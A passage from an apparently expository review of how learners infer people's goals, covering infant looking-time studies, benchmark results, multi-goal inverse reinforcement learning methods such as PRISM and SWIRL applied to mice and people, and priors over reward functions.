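Experiments with infants can show which assumption people start from, because infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Suppose an infant watches one actor repeatedly choose a ball over a bear, and then a new actor chooses between them. If the infant assumes that people share preferences, it should look longer when the new actor picks the bear. If it assumes that each goal belongs to only one actor (a one-to-one prior), it should look longer when the new actor picks the ball. If it assumes that preferences are specific to each person, neither choice should surprise it.

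Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 30 infants aged about 13 months in Shanghai. The infants repeatedly watched a video of an actor picking one of two objects and saying "I like this", until their attention dropped. The objects then swapped places and changed colour but kept their shapes. When the same actor chose the other shape, the infants looked for 27.9 seconds in total, compared with 15.2 seconds when the actor chose the original shape. For a new actor, the times were 13.7 and 14.7 seconds, not a significant difference. A second experiment with another 30 infants gave the same pattern, with 27.4 and 27.6 seconds for the new actor.

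Liu and Sun weren't testing for exclusivity, but their results fit person-specific preferences better than a one-to-one prior. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a small effect is easy to miss with groups of 30 infants, and one measure points towards exclusivity. In the first experiment, the actors also asked the infants "which one do I like?" When the new actor asked, the infants' first look lasted longer on the object the familiar actor had passed over (0.74 seconds) than on the one the familiar actor had chosen (0.50 seconds). But total looking times didn't differ significantly, and the new actor always asked just after the familiar one. The infants had spent most of that earlier question looking at the familiar actor's object, so they may have been ready to look at the other one.

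The Baby Intuitions Benchmark adapts several experiments on infants into tests for machines. Unlike AGENT, a similar benchmark, it includes a task with more than one agent. Its short animations show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. A learner first watches eight clips in which one agent always goes to the same one of two objects, wherever they are placed. In the test clips, either this agent or a new one goes to one of the objects. A successful learner should expect the familiar agent to choose the same object as before, but have weak or no expectations about the new agent.

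Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next action, and the third predicted the next video frame. For each pair of test clips, the researchers recorded whether the network made a larger error on the clip that should be more surprising. Guessing would be right half the time. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) later tested a Bayesian learner on the same tasks.

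| Learner | One agent, objects swap places (% correct) | Familiar or new agent (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction, simple network | 26.3 | 48.7 |
| Action prediction, recurrent network | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Video prediction | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| Bayesian learner | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The networks tended to predict that an agent would go to the nearer object, whichever one it had chosen before. They failed even with a single agent, so their scores with two agents don't show that they had particular difficulty telling agents apart.

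The Bayesian learner estimates a separate β and separate probabilities of choosing each object for each agent. If the prior over choices counts as one imaginary choice of each object, then after an agent chooses the same object eight times, the learner assigns a probability of (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9 to the agent choosing it again. This probability starts at 0.5 for each new agent. The model allows two agents to prefer the same object. The comparison with the networks is slightly uneven because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their learner the positions of the agents and objects directly, while the networks had to work from images.

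A learner that assumes agents never share goals could also pass much of this test. It would assign a low probability to the familiar agent switching to the other object, but not to a new agent going there. Detecting this assumption would require comparing a new agent going to the familiar agent's object with a new agent going to the other one. The benchmark includes both events, but Gandhi and colleagues hold that an observer should have no expectation about either.

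Infants don't clearly pass the task either. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed it to 49 infants aged 11 months. The infants looked slightly longer when a new agent chose the other object than when the familiar agent switched to it, which was the opposite of the prediction, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.071). Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the new agent drew attention because it was new, since it appeared in only one of the two clips. Earlier experiments that found person-specific preferences had shown the new actor in both. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, report that a video transformer, a newer kind of network, matches infants' responses across the benchmark more closely than the recurrent networks did, but a model could match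 the infants on this task without getting the right answer.

### Where exclusive goals are plausible

None of the IRL studies described so far directly compares a one-to-one prior with priors that treat goals as independent or shared. Gandhi and colleagues note that IRL methods often model one agent at a time, and such methods cannot represent a rule about pairs of agents. For now, the case for a one-to-one prior depends mainly on what the modeller knows about the people or machines being modelled.

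This assumption works best when agents divide the work. If a warehouse dispatcher gives each delivery to one worker, then seeing a worker head for the loading bay makes it less likely that anyone else is going there for the same parcel. The prior relies on how the dispatcher assigns jobs, so it fails if the dispatcher sends two people to lift something heavy.

Several people may want an object that only one of them can take, so such objects support the prior less often than one might expect. In an experiment described in *Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access*, 24 infants watched two animated agents approach a single reward. The agents stopped, looked at each other and moved forward again, until one backed away with a disappointed "Hmmm" and the other took the reward. Both agents wanted the reward, though only one could have it. A learner that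 strictly rules out shared goals would have to infer that one agent wanted something else, and it would fail to predict the conflict. The limit of one person per object applies to who gets the object, and it extends to who wants it only if people avoid the contest beforehand, for instance by booking or taking turns.

People share many goals because they have the same needs. At noon most of an office may want lunch, and in a fire everyone wants to reach the exit. People also imitate each other. Ben may go to the café because Ada did, so her choice is evidence that he will make the same one. People also cooperate, and *Better Together* reports that infants already expect agents to cooperate at 14 months.

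Whether agents share a goal depends partly on how the modeller describes it. Two cooks making one dinner share that goal, but if one chops the onions while the other boils the rice, their immediate goals are different. A prior that assigns each goal to only one agent could therefore suit the separate jobs but be wrong about the dinner. If goals are described in enough detail, a strict ban on identical goals excludes almost nothing. For example, two people will hardly ever have identical goals if each goal includes the exact number of extra steps the person would take to avoid a puddle. To have any effect in such cases, a prior would have to penalise goals for being similar.

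If the modeller doesn't know how often people share goals, the learner can estimate it. Gandhi and Lake similarly suggest that an ideal word learner would decide from the data how strongly to rely on mutual exclusivity. With two people and two equally popular destinations, λ is the odds that the two share a goal. If 15 of the last 20 pairs of colleagues who left the office together went to the same place, a rough estimate of λ is 15 / 5 = 3. In the example with Ada and Ben, this value raises the probability that Ben wants the café from 0.60 to 0.74, whereas the strict ban lowered it to 0.27.

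## Goals that change during a behaviour or are pursued together

Grouping methods and the one-to-one prior both assign each person only one goal for a whole demonstration, but people have more than one goal on many walks. A person might buy a coffee and then go to the library, pursuing one goal after the other, or head for the library while trying to avoid puddles, in which case both goals affect the same steps.

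IRL methods can relax the single-goal prior in two ways. Switching methods assume exactly one goal is active at each step, but allow that goal to change between steps. Additive methods assume several goals are active at once, and add up the value each gives to an action.

### One active goal that can change

The simplest switching method is a hidden Markov model, in which the learner never sees the active goal and the next goal depends only on the present one. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, combine K reward functions with a table of switching probabilities:

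Λ_ij = P(next goal = j | present goal = i)

The changing-goal prior in the maze experiments was a special case, with known goals and the same probability for every switch. Zhu and colleagues estimate the whole table from behaviour, along with the reward functions. They use expectation-maximisation, but assign goals to individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. The weights for a step also depend on the steps before and after it. The new Λ_ij is then the expected number of moves from goal i to goal j, divided by the expected number of moves from goal i to any goal, including i.

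A switching probability also implies how long a goal lasts. If the chance of dropping a goal is p at every step, the goal lasts exactly k steps with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1) · p, and 1/p steps on average. Suppose a thirsty mouse has a 0.1 chance per step of losing interest in water, and later a 0.02 chance per step of wanting it again. On average, it will look for water for 10 steps at a time and do other things for 50, so it spends about a sixth of its time on water.

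Much of the evidence on switching comes from experiments with mice. In Rosenberg and colleagues (2021), ten water-deprived mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth that had 127 locations and a water port at one dead end. Zhu and colleagues fitted their method to 200 runs and found two goals, which they called "thirsty" (reaching the water) and "tired" (going back to the entrance and staying there). Mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than from tired to thirsty.

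A weakness of this model is that the chance of switching goals depends only on the current goal. With p = 0.1, a mouse that has been looking for water for thirty steps will keep looking for another ten on average, just like one that has only started. The most likely duration of any goal is a single step. The model also leaves out what causes a switch. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave, but in the model it is no more likely to lose interest in water at the port than anywhere else.

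### Letting the situation and the past matter

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method that makes two changes. The probability of the animal's next goal depends on its location as well as its current goal, and the reward can depend on where the animal has just been.

They fitted it to the same mice, using 238 sequences of 500 steps, and found three goals: water, exploration and home. Under the exploration goal, the inferred reward at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes sense if the port has just run dry. Both changes improved the held-out likelihood, the probability a fitted model gives to behaviour it was not fitted on. The full version also produced more sensible segments, as its water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port,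 while some of the simpler versions' water segments included no visit.

This kind of memory multiplies the number of states. With 127 locations there are 16,129 pairs of present and previous location, and about two million combinations of three. Versions that remembered three or four locations had an even higher held-out likelihood on these mice, so two locations were probably too few. But more memory doesn't always help. When Ke and colleagues modelled mice wandering in an empty arena as sequences of movements such as grooming and sniffing, making the reward depend on the previous movement lowered the held-out likelihood. They suspect this happened because their data preparation merged repeated movements, which obscured how much time had passed.

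A goal can also change in response to an opponent. *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks* (Iqbal and Pearson, 2017) models pairs of macaques playing a penalty-shot video game, one moving the ball and the other the goalie. In the model, each player's goal is the point on the screen it is heading for, and its next goal depends on its current goal and on both players' positions and speeds. In games simulated with the fitted model, the ball generally changed course earlier if the goalie had started in the right direction.

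### PRISM

PRISM, the method in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), replaces the switching table with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the past at every step. Nobody has to choose in advance how far back the memory goes.

1. At each step, the network reads the location and the action, updates its summary, and outputs a weight f_k for each of the K goals.
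2. The learner combines these weights with how well each goal explains the action:

   w_k = f_k · P(action | state, goal k) / Σ_j f_j · P(action | state, goal j)

3. It trains the network to output weights closer to w, refits the reward functions using w as in other forms of expectation-maximisation, and starts again.

Suppose the network gives the café a weight of 0.7 and the library 0.3, and the person in the corridor steps east. With β = 1, this step has a probability of 0.12 if the café is the active goal and 0.88 if the library is. The café's weight falls to 0.7 × 0.12 / (0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88), or about 0.24.

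Sheng and colleagues prove that the update separates exactly into one problem for the network and one for each reward function, so the learner can solve for each reward function directly. The network has only about 50,000 parameters, and fitting the labyrinth data took about five minutes on a laptop.

PRISM has no explicit probability of keeping a goal. For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues instead penalised abrupt changes in the network's weights. They point out that these penalties are not a prior over sequences of goals. A version they tried with such a prior had a similar likelihood but gave reward functions that were harder to interpret.

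#### A simulated agent that gets frustrated

The first test used a program that heads for a far corner of a 5-by-5 grid but sometimes runs into barriers. After c barriers, it gives up and turns back with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and the count resets to zero whenever it switches. A memoryless model can't represent this, because the chance of giving up depends on how many barriers the program has met.

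PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood on this task, with Zhu and colleagues' hidden Markov method close behind. The table shows how far each method's learned policies fall short of the true ones, measured with the true reward functions (0 is perfect).

| Method | Reaching the corner | Turning back |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two goals | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hidden Markov, two goals | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| The same reward solver, one goal | 2.06 | 6.74 |
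| Maximum causal entropy, one goal | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy, one goal | 6.61 | 6.76 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest error for both goals, but a single-goal method did better on reaching the corner. For that goal, PRISM's advantage over the hidden Markov method is also small relative to the uncertainty of 0.37 in PRISM's score. The advantage is clearer for turning back, the goal that depends on the hidden count.

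#### Mice, and a robot arm that people controlled

On the mouse labyrinth, PRISM with three goals found water, home and exploration, as SWIRL had. The last test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people moving a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues used 2,048 clusters of camera images as states and 32 clusters of arm movements as actions. With four goals, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle.

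The scores are average log-likelihoods on held-out data, where closer to zero is better.

| Data | Who produced the behaviour | PRISM | Best other method | PRISM with one goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | Ten mice | −0.65 (3 goals) | −0.73 (SWIRL) | −0.87 |
| BridgeData V2 | People operating a robot arm | −1.17 (4 goals) | none tested | −2.52 |

If the labyrinth scores are natural logarithms per step, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52, compared with 0.48 for SWIRL and 0.42 for the model with one goal. The comparison used the version of SWIRL that remembers two locations, although Ke and colleagues had found that versions with longer memories did better.

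On BridgeData V2, the score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added goals, reaching −0.82 with six. They chose four because with more goals the segments became too short to interpret. They had no independent record of what the operators were trying to do, so the only evidence for the four phases is that they look reasonable. Reaching, grasping and carrying could also be parts of one goal, such as moving a pot to the stove.

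### Whether the goals are really discrete

Sheng and colleagues say their results suggest discrete goal switching in both biological and artificial agents. The evidence for artificial agents is weak because the researchers designed the program on the grid to switch goals, and people controlled the robot arm.

The likelihoods are also hard to interpret because, as the paper describes it, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. The network can therefore use the action to choose a goal that "predicts" it. Suppose the person in the corridor flips a coin before every step. A learner that uses only past steps can't give the actual steps a typical probability above 0.5, which is a score of −0.69. A network that also uses the present step can put all its weight on the café whenever the person steps west and on the library whenever they step east. Every step then gets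 a probability of 0.88, a score of −0.13, and the person appears to switch decisively between two goals.

If Sheng and colleagues calculated their held-out scores with the same input, some of PRISM's advantage may come from this. The penalties on abrupt changes should limit the effect in the labyrinth, but the BridgeData V2 experiment didn't use them. Using several goals doesn't always improve the score, though. With three goals, a version of PRISM that used a transformer network instead scored −0.87 on the labyrinth, no better than a single goal.

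Even a clean improvement over a single-goal model would show only that one fixed reward function isn't enough. The alternative to switching is gradual change, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed when they modelled mice in the same labyrinth:

reward at time t = Σ_k α_k(t) · (goal map k)

Each goal map gives a reward for each location, and its weight α_k(t) drifts a little at each step. For the water-deprived mice, the weight on water started high and fell while the weight on home rose. After about six seconds, the entrance became more rewarding than the water port. This model did much better on held-out runs than models with a fixed reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards whose weights vary over time.

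Zhu and colleagues compared their switching method with this gradual one and concluded that a step function describes the mice better. Their method predicted held-out runs better. But the two methods also use different algorithms to infer rewards, and in a simulated test, their method performed better even with only one goal, when nothing could switch or drift. A fair comparison would use the same algorithm for both.

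The shape of the recovered change also depends on the model. Ashwood and colleagues fit one set of weight curves to all the runs. If every mouse switches abruptly, but some after four seconds and others after eight, the shared curve will fall gradually. A hidden Markov model can only represent a slow loss of thirst as a jump, or as several jumps if it includes enough goals.

Separate reward functions may also represent separate strategies. In another of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, nine thirsty mice repeatedly chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. The method found three "intentions", in which the mice chose correctly 86, 64 and 56 per cent of the time. The mice presumably wanted water throughout, but sometimes exploited what they knew, sometimes explored and sometimes paid little attention.

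Evidence from outside the behaviour could help test inferred goals. Ke and colleagues compared the rewards inferred for the mice in the empty arena with recorded levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the five modes and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the others. This is some evidence that the model captured something about reward, but it doesn't show that the mice changed goals abruptly.

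### Several goals at once

Somebody crossing a busy room follows a route, avoids furniture and perhaps picks something up on the way. A switching method has to assign each step to one of these goals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, instead treat each goal as a module with its own values, and add them:

Q(s, a) = Σ_n Q⁽ⁿ⁾(s, a)

For a single object, each module's value has a simple form:

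Q⁽ⁿ⁾(s, a) = r⁽ⁿ⁾ · (γ⁽ⁿ⁾)^d

Here, r⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward for reaching the object, which is negative for an obstacle, and d is the distance to it after action a. The discount factor γ⁽ⁿ⁾ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the object's influence fades with distance. If there are several obstacles, the learner adds a term for each, with the same r and γ. It estimates r and γ for every module, using the Boltzmann formula for the choice of action.

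Suppose a person has an obstacle two steps ahead and a target just behind it, three steps ahead. The target has r = 20 and γ = 0.9, and the obstacle has r = −20 and γ = 0.3. Stepping forward brings the person one step closer to both, and stepping aside leaves both distances the same.

| Action | Target's value | Obstacle's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 | −20 × 0.3 = −6.0 | 10.2 |
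| Aside | 20 × 0.9³ = 14.6 | −20 × 0.3² = −1.8 | 12.8 |

The sums differ by 2.6, so with β = 1 the person steps aside with probability 0.93. The target alone would favour a step ahead by about 5 to 1, and the obstacle alone would favour a step aside by about 67 to 1. Adding the values multiplies these odds, giving about 13 to 1 in favour of stepping aside. The person would be more likely to walk into the obstacle only if the target were worth more than about 52.

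The learner needs to see choices at several distances to tell r and γ apart. At this distance, a target with r = 13 and γ = 0.5 would have almost exactly the same effect on the choice as one with r = 20 and γ = 0.9. Six steps further back, the first target's effect would be more than thirty times weaker than the second's.

Summing the modules' values also saves computation. A standard learner needs a separate state for every combination of object positions, so the number of states multiplies with each new object, whereas the modular learner only adds one more term. But the sum is an approximation, because each module's value assumes that the person will go straight to its own object, and they can't go straight to both a target on the left and another on the right.

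### Walking through a virtual room

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on recordings of 25 students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wore headsets and walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. A grey path on the floor led to the exit, and around it were 12 blue spheres (the targets) and 12 red cubes (the obstacles), which disappeared when a student touched them. Each student walked through the room four times under each of four instructions:

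- follow the path
- follow the path and avoid the obstacles
- follow the path and collect the targets
- do all three

Nobody received money or points. Touching an object that the instructions mentioned set off a fanfare if it was a target or a buzzer if it was an obstacle. Touching any other object made only a soft pop.

A person's true reward function can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues checked the inferred rewards against the instructions students received. The reward for targets rose when students had to collect them, and the penalty for obstacles rose when students had to avoid them, as expected if the inferred rewards are meaningful. Obstacles kept some penalty even when the instructions didn't mention them, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be a habit from avoiding real obstacles.

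Zhang and colleagues used the last instruction, which had students do all three tasks, for a stricter check. They combined the obstacle values from the "avoid" condition, the target values from the "collect" condition and the average of the path values from both conditions, then compared the result with their estimates for students doing all three tasks. The rewards are rescaled to add up to 1, and the obstacle reward is shown without its minus sign.

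| Source of the estimate | Target r | Obstacle r | Path r | Target γ | Obstacle γ | Path γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined from two instructions | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 | 0.773 | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| Students doing all three | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.936 |

The match is very close, and it could easily have failed, for instance if students busy collecting targets had stopped caring about obstacles. It held only for the goals mentioned in the instructions, since the values for irrelevant objects were not stable across conditions. All the students did the conditions in the same order, though Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with varied orders found no obvious effect of order.

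To test the model's predictions, they fitted it to three of a student's walks under one instruction and tested it on the fourth, where the path and objects were in new places. At each step, they put the model where the student had been and measured the angle between the direction it chose and the student's. Choosing at random would give an average error of 90 degrees.

| Model | Path | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
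|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full modular model | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
| Rewards set from the instructions, γ fitted | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Rewards fitted, γ = 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Rewards fitted, γ = 0.5 | 21.5° | 36.0° | 34.2° | 39.1° |
| Rewards fitted, γ = 0.1 | 31.7° | 39.4° | 36.2° | 41.4° |
| Bayesian IRL without modules | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |

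The modular models did far better than Bayesian IRL, which had to learn about a large number of states from about 100 data points per walk. Fitting the rewards helped less. A model that gave a reward of 1 or −1 to whatever the instructions mentioned, and 0 to everything else, was slightly better than the full model on the path alone and almost as good with obstacles. The full model was more accurate by 2 to 3 degrees when there were targets to collect, and it came closest overall to the numbers of targets and obstacles that students touched over a whole walk.

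These results show that three modules added together can describe how people walk through such a room. They leave open whether people pursue goals simultaneously or alternate between them, because none of the baselines was a switching model. Zhang and colleagues also chose the modules by hand to match the instructions. They name more flexible ways to combine modules, such as attending to some and ignoring others, as an open question.

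### One path, two explanations

Suppose the person in the example above starts two steps further back, so the obstacle is four steps ahead and the target is five. They take two steps forward and then one to the side. The table shows the probability of each step under the additive model and under each goal separately.

| Step | Both goals added | Only reaching the target | Only avoiding the obstacle |
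|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Ahead | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Aside | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Under the additive model, the person wanted to reach the target and avoid the obstacle all along, but the obstacle had little influence until it was close, whereas under the switching model, the person probably wanted only to reach the target at first and then only to avoid the obstacle. If the person starts with the target as their goal and has a 0.2 chance of switching at each step, the whole path has a probability of about 0.20 under the switching model, compared with 0.37 under the additive model. Such a small difference could easily come from the chosen values of r, γ and the switching probability.

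Moving the target to the right of the obstacle would help to distinguish the additive model from the switching model. Suppose a person about to step round the obstacle would end up two steps from the target by going right and four steps from it by going left, and equally far from the obstacle either way. The additive model gives the right side a probability of 0.96, because the target still matters while the person avoids the obstacle. In the switching model, if avoiding the obstacle is the only active goal, left and right are equally likely. Which way people step round a number of such obstacles would therefore be evidence about whether the target still affects them.

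A switching learner could still explain a preference for the right by adding a third reward function, for reaching the target without touching the obstacle, but that function already combines two goals. Ashwood and colleagues' model can represent both adding goals and switching between them, because it sums goal maps whose weights can change. The model is additive if the weights are constant and switches if they jump between 0 and 1. Fitting such a model to people's walks could show how much adding and how much switching are needed to explain them. However, the experiments on switching used mice, macaques and a remote-controlled robot arm, and the experiment with walking people tested only fixed sums.

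## Assumptions about what goals are like

Switching and additive methods allow for a person having several goals, but they don't specify which goals are plausible. In the virtual room, Zhang and colleagues chose the three modules, and in the corridor the list of destinations was short enough to write out. For most real tasks nobody can write such a list, so the learner needs a rule that spreads probability over a very large set of goals and gives more to the kinds people tend to have.

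### Only a few things matter

Many IRL methods describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of water on the ground. A common assumption is that most of the weights are zero or close to it. The Laplace prior expresses this for a single weight w:

P(w) = (1 / 2b) · exp(−|w| / b)

The number b sets how far from zero the weights tend to be. To find the most probable set of weights, the learner maximises the logarithm of the posterior:

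log posterior = log P(behaviour | weights) − (1/b) · Σ|w| + a constant

The middle term is an L1 penalty, so an L1-penalised fit returns the most probable weights under a Laplace prior. A normal prior instead penalises the squares of the weights. Small weights have tiny squares, so a nearly useless feature can keep a small weight. Under the L1 penalty, a feature gets no weight unless it improves the fit by at least 1/b per unit of weight. According to *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most non-Bayesian IRL algorithms amount to a search for the most probable reward under some prior.

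Ada, who went round nine of ten puddles, had a puddle penalty of 4.2. Suppose each puddle contains one unit of water and 0.8 units of mud. Her penalty for a puddle is then (water weight) + 0.8 × (mud weight), and her walks determine only this total. The table uses b = 1 and a normal prior with the same variance.

| Behaviour | Prior | Water weight | Mud weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 puddles avoided | None | Any mix that totals 4.2 | |
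| The same | Normal | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| The same | Laplace | 3.4 | 0 |
| The same, plus one detour round a dry, muddy patch | Laplace | 0.3 | 3.9 |

With the Laplace prior, the learner drops mud. If Ada dislikes only wet feet, this is correct, and so is the learner's prediction that she will usually walk straight across dry mud, going round it with probability 0.12. If she dislikes only mud, she will go round the same patch about nine times in ten, and a robot using these weights will lead her through it. The ten puddles fit both accounts equally well, and the learner kept water because of the units. If somebody had recorded mud on a scale that gave each puddle 1.6 units, the learner would have dropped water instead.

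The last row is more encouraging, since one detour round a dry patch moves nearly all the weight to mud. A sparse prior does the most harm when two features always occur together in the demonstrations and occur separately only later, when a robot is already acting on the result. Keeping the whole posterior offers some protection. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) points out that under a Laplace prior, the single most probable answer contains exact zeros but samples from the full posterior do not. A fully Bayesian learner would therefore still treat mud as something Ada might mind.

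Assuming that only a few features matter saves the most data when there are many candidate features. In linear regression, if the features aren't too strongly correlated, the amount of data an L1-penalised fit needs grows mainly with the number of features that matter, and only slowly with the total number of candidates.

### Goals that seldom change, and features that nobody listed

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies the same idea to rewards that change over time. Its sparsity prior favours the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes. The algorithm starts at the end of the behaviour and extends one constant reward backwards until that reward can no longer explain the actions, then starts a new one from that point. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible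 number of changes.

Shehab and colleagues' rank prior assumes that the reward at every moment is a mixture of a few feature maps. The learner does not need to be given these maps. If it writes the reward at each moment as one column of a matrix, the matrix's rank is the number of maps needed. Minimising rank directly is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values. This sum stands in for the rank, much as an L1 penalty stands in for the number of non-zero weights.

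The test of the sparsity prior used a 5-by-5 grid, 50 steps of behaviour, and a reward that changed five times. The last column measures how well the inferred periods match the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give.

| Recorded trajectories | Switches found (true number 5) | Match with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
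| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

No animal or person will provide eight million trajectories. The method needs so many because it estimates the probability of each action separately for every square at every step. Even 200,000 trajectories amount to an average of 8,000 visits to each combination of square and step. The prior picks out one answer from the many that fit, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to measure the behaviour. With too little data, the method always found too few switches, so an agent that changes its mind often will look steadier than it is.

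Shehab and colleagues tested the rank prior on a simulated agent with two features, home and water, whose weights drifted. They gave each method the agent's exact policy on an open grid, then used the learned rewards on grids with new barriers or with squares that were hard to leave. On the grid with barriers, the policy from the rank prior gave the agent's behaviour an average log-likelihood of −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward. Ashwood and colleagues' method, which assumes gradually drifting weights, scored −1.355, and a method with one fixed reward scored −1.324. Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour alone can't guarantee this kind of transfer, so here the prior supplied the missing information. The prior was also exactly true of the simulated agent, which had only two features.

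### Preferences built from parts

A weighted sum can't express how much somebody wants a pair of bicycle wheels, because that depends on whether they have a frame. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, borrow three formulas from economics for the value of having A units of one good and B units of another:

Substitutes: u = α · A + (1 − α) · B

Complements: u = min(α · A, (1 − α) · B)

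Cobb-Douglas: u = A^α · B^(1 − α)

Two brands of cherry soda are substitutes, since either will do. Frames and wheels are complements, since extra wheels are useless without another frame. Cobb-Douglas preferences lie in between. A mixture is best, but more of either good still helps. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the goods.

In one of Bergen and colleagues' scenarios, John chooses a holiday with 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over one with 4 days on the beach and 2 on a cruise. The next year he can have 5 days of each, or 8 on the beach and 2 on a cruise. Suppose he always takes the option he values more. With their prior on α, which favours middle values, the probability that he picks 5 days of each is about 0.68 if beach and cruise are substitutes, 0.93 under Cobb-Douglas and 1 if they are complements. John's first choice is much more informative under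 some of these structures than under others.

Bergen and colleagues gave 480 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 11 scenarios of this kind, with the quantities varied in 16 ways. The matching formula predicted people's answers best in all four scenarios with substitutes and in three of the four with complements. The substitutes formula did better in two of the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios. People therefore seem to treat complements differently from other goods, but the experiment gave no evidence that they distinguish Cobb-Douglas from substitutes. Simple rules, such as copying the ratio in the first choice, often matched the answers as well as the utility formulas did, so people may not be calculating utilities.

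The researchers chose the formula for each scenario by hand. A learner with the wrong formula can misjudge what a person wants. For example, if it treats frames and wheels as substitutes and sees a person who owns a frame buy wheels, it will infer that the person prefers wheels to frames, and may bring more wheels.

### Goals as short programs

Three formulas can't cover everything people want, but a small language can describe an unlimited number of goals. A grammar turns such a language into a prior by giving each of its rules a probability. Here is a grammar for the corridor with four named places:

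- Goal → be at *Place* (0.7)
- Goal → *Goal*, then *Goal* (0.2)
- Goal → if *Weather*, *Goal* (0.1)
- Place → café, library, kiosk or bench (0.25 each)
- Weather → rain or dry (0.5 each)

The probability of a goal is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it.

| Goal | Calculation | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Be at the café | 0.7 × 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Be at the café, then be at the library | 0.2 × 0.175 × 0.175 | 0.006 |
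| If it rains, be at the library | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.175 | 0.009 |

Longer programs are automatically less probable. Each extra stop at a named place multiplies the prior by 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.035, or about 1 in 29. At β = 1, a detour of two squares is enough to outweigh this penalty. A preference for simplicity could not separate a person's planner from their reward, but here the behaviour model is fixed, so the prior only has to choose between goals.

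The result depends heavily on the vocabulary. If the language had a single word for "café, then library", with a probability of 0.05, that errand would be eight times as probable. The grammar also can't describe walking about to stretch one's legs, so a learner has to interpret such a walk as a long list of stops or as mistakes.

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied what goals people invent by asking participants to make up single-player games in a simulated room full of toys. The researchers translated 98 games into programs that score a player's actions. Much of the games' content was common sense that a prior could use. For example, participants threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls.

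The programs contained 126 distinct structures, ignoring which objects filled them. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. A grammar fitted to these games could give the common structures high prior probability, so that a few observations would identify them. But because half of the structures appeared in only one game, the next person's game may well contain a new one.

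For their main model, Davidson and colleagues trained a score to rank real games above randomly damaged ones, using 89 properties of a program, rather than fitting a grammar of this kind. They then searched for new programs with high scores. When 100 people rated the results, new games of the same general type as a human game did about as well as the human games on all seven measures, including how human-like and how much fun they seemed. Raters found new games less human-like and less fun to watch when no participant had invented a game of that type. A learned prior might fail in a similar way, though this score isn't a probability.

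### Six shots at a basket

In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues used goal programs to infer people's goals. Participants played a game in which they launched a ball at bins, boxes, portals and conveyor belts. They made up 394 goals, such as landing the ball in a basket for 10 points with 2 more for breaking a box, and recorded at least six attempts at each. The researchers used 354 of these goals.

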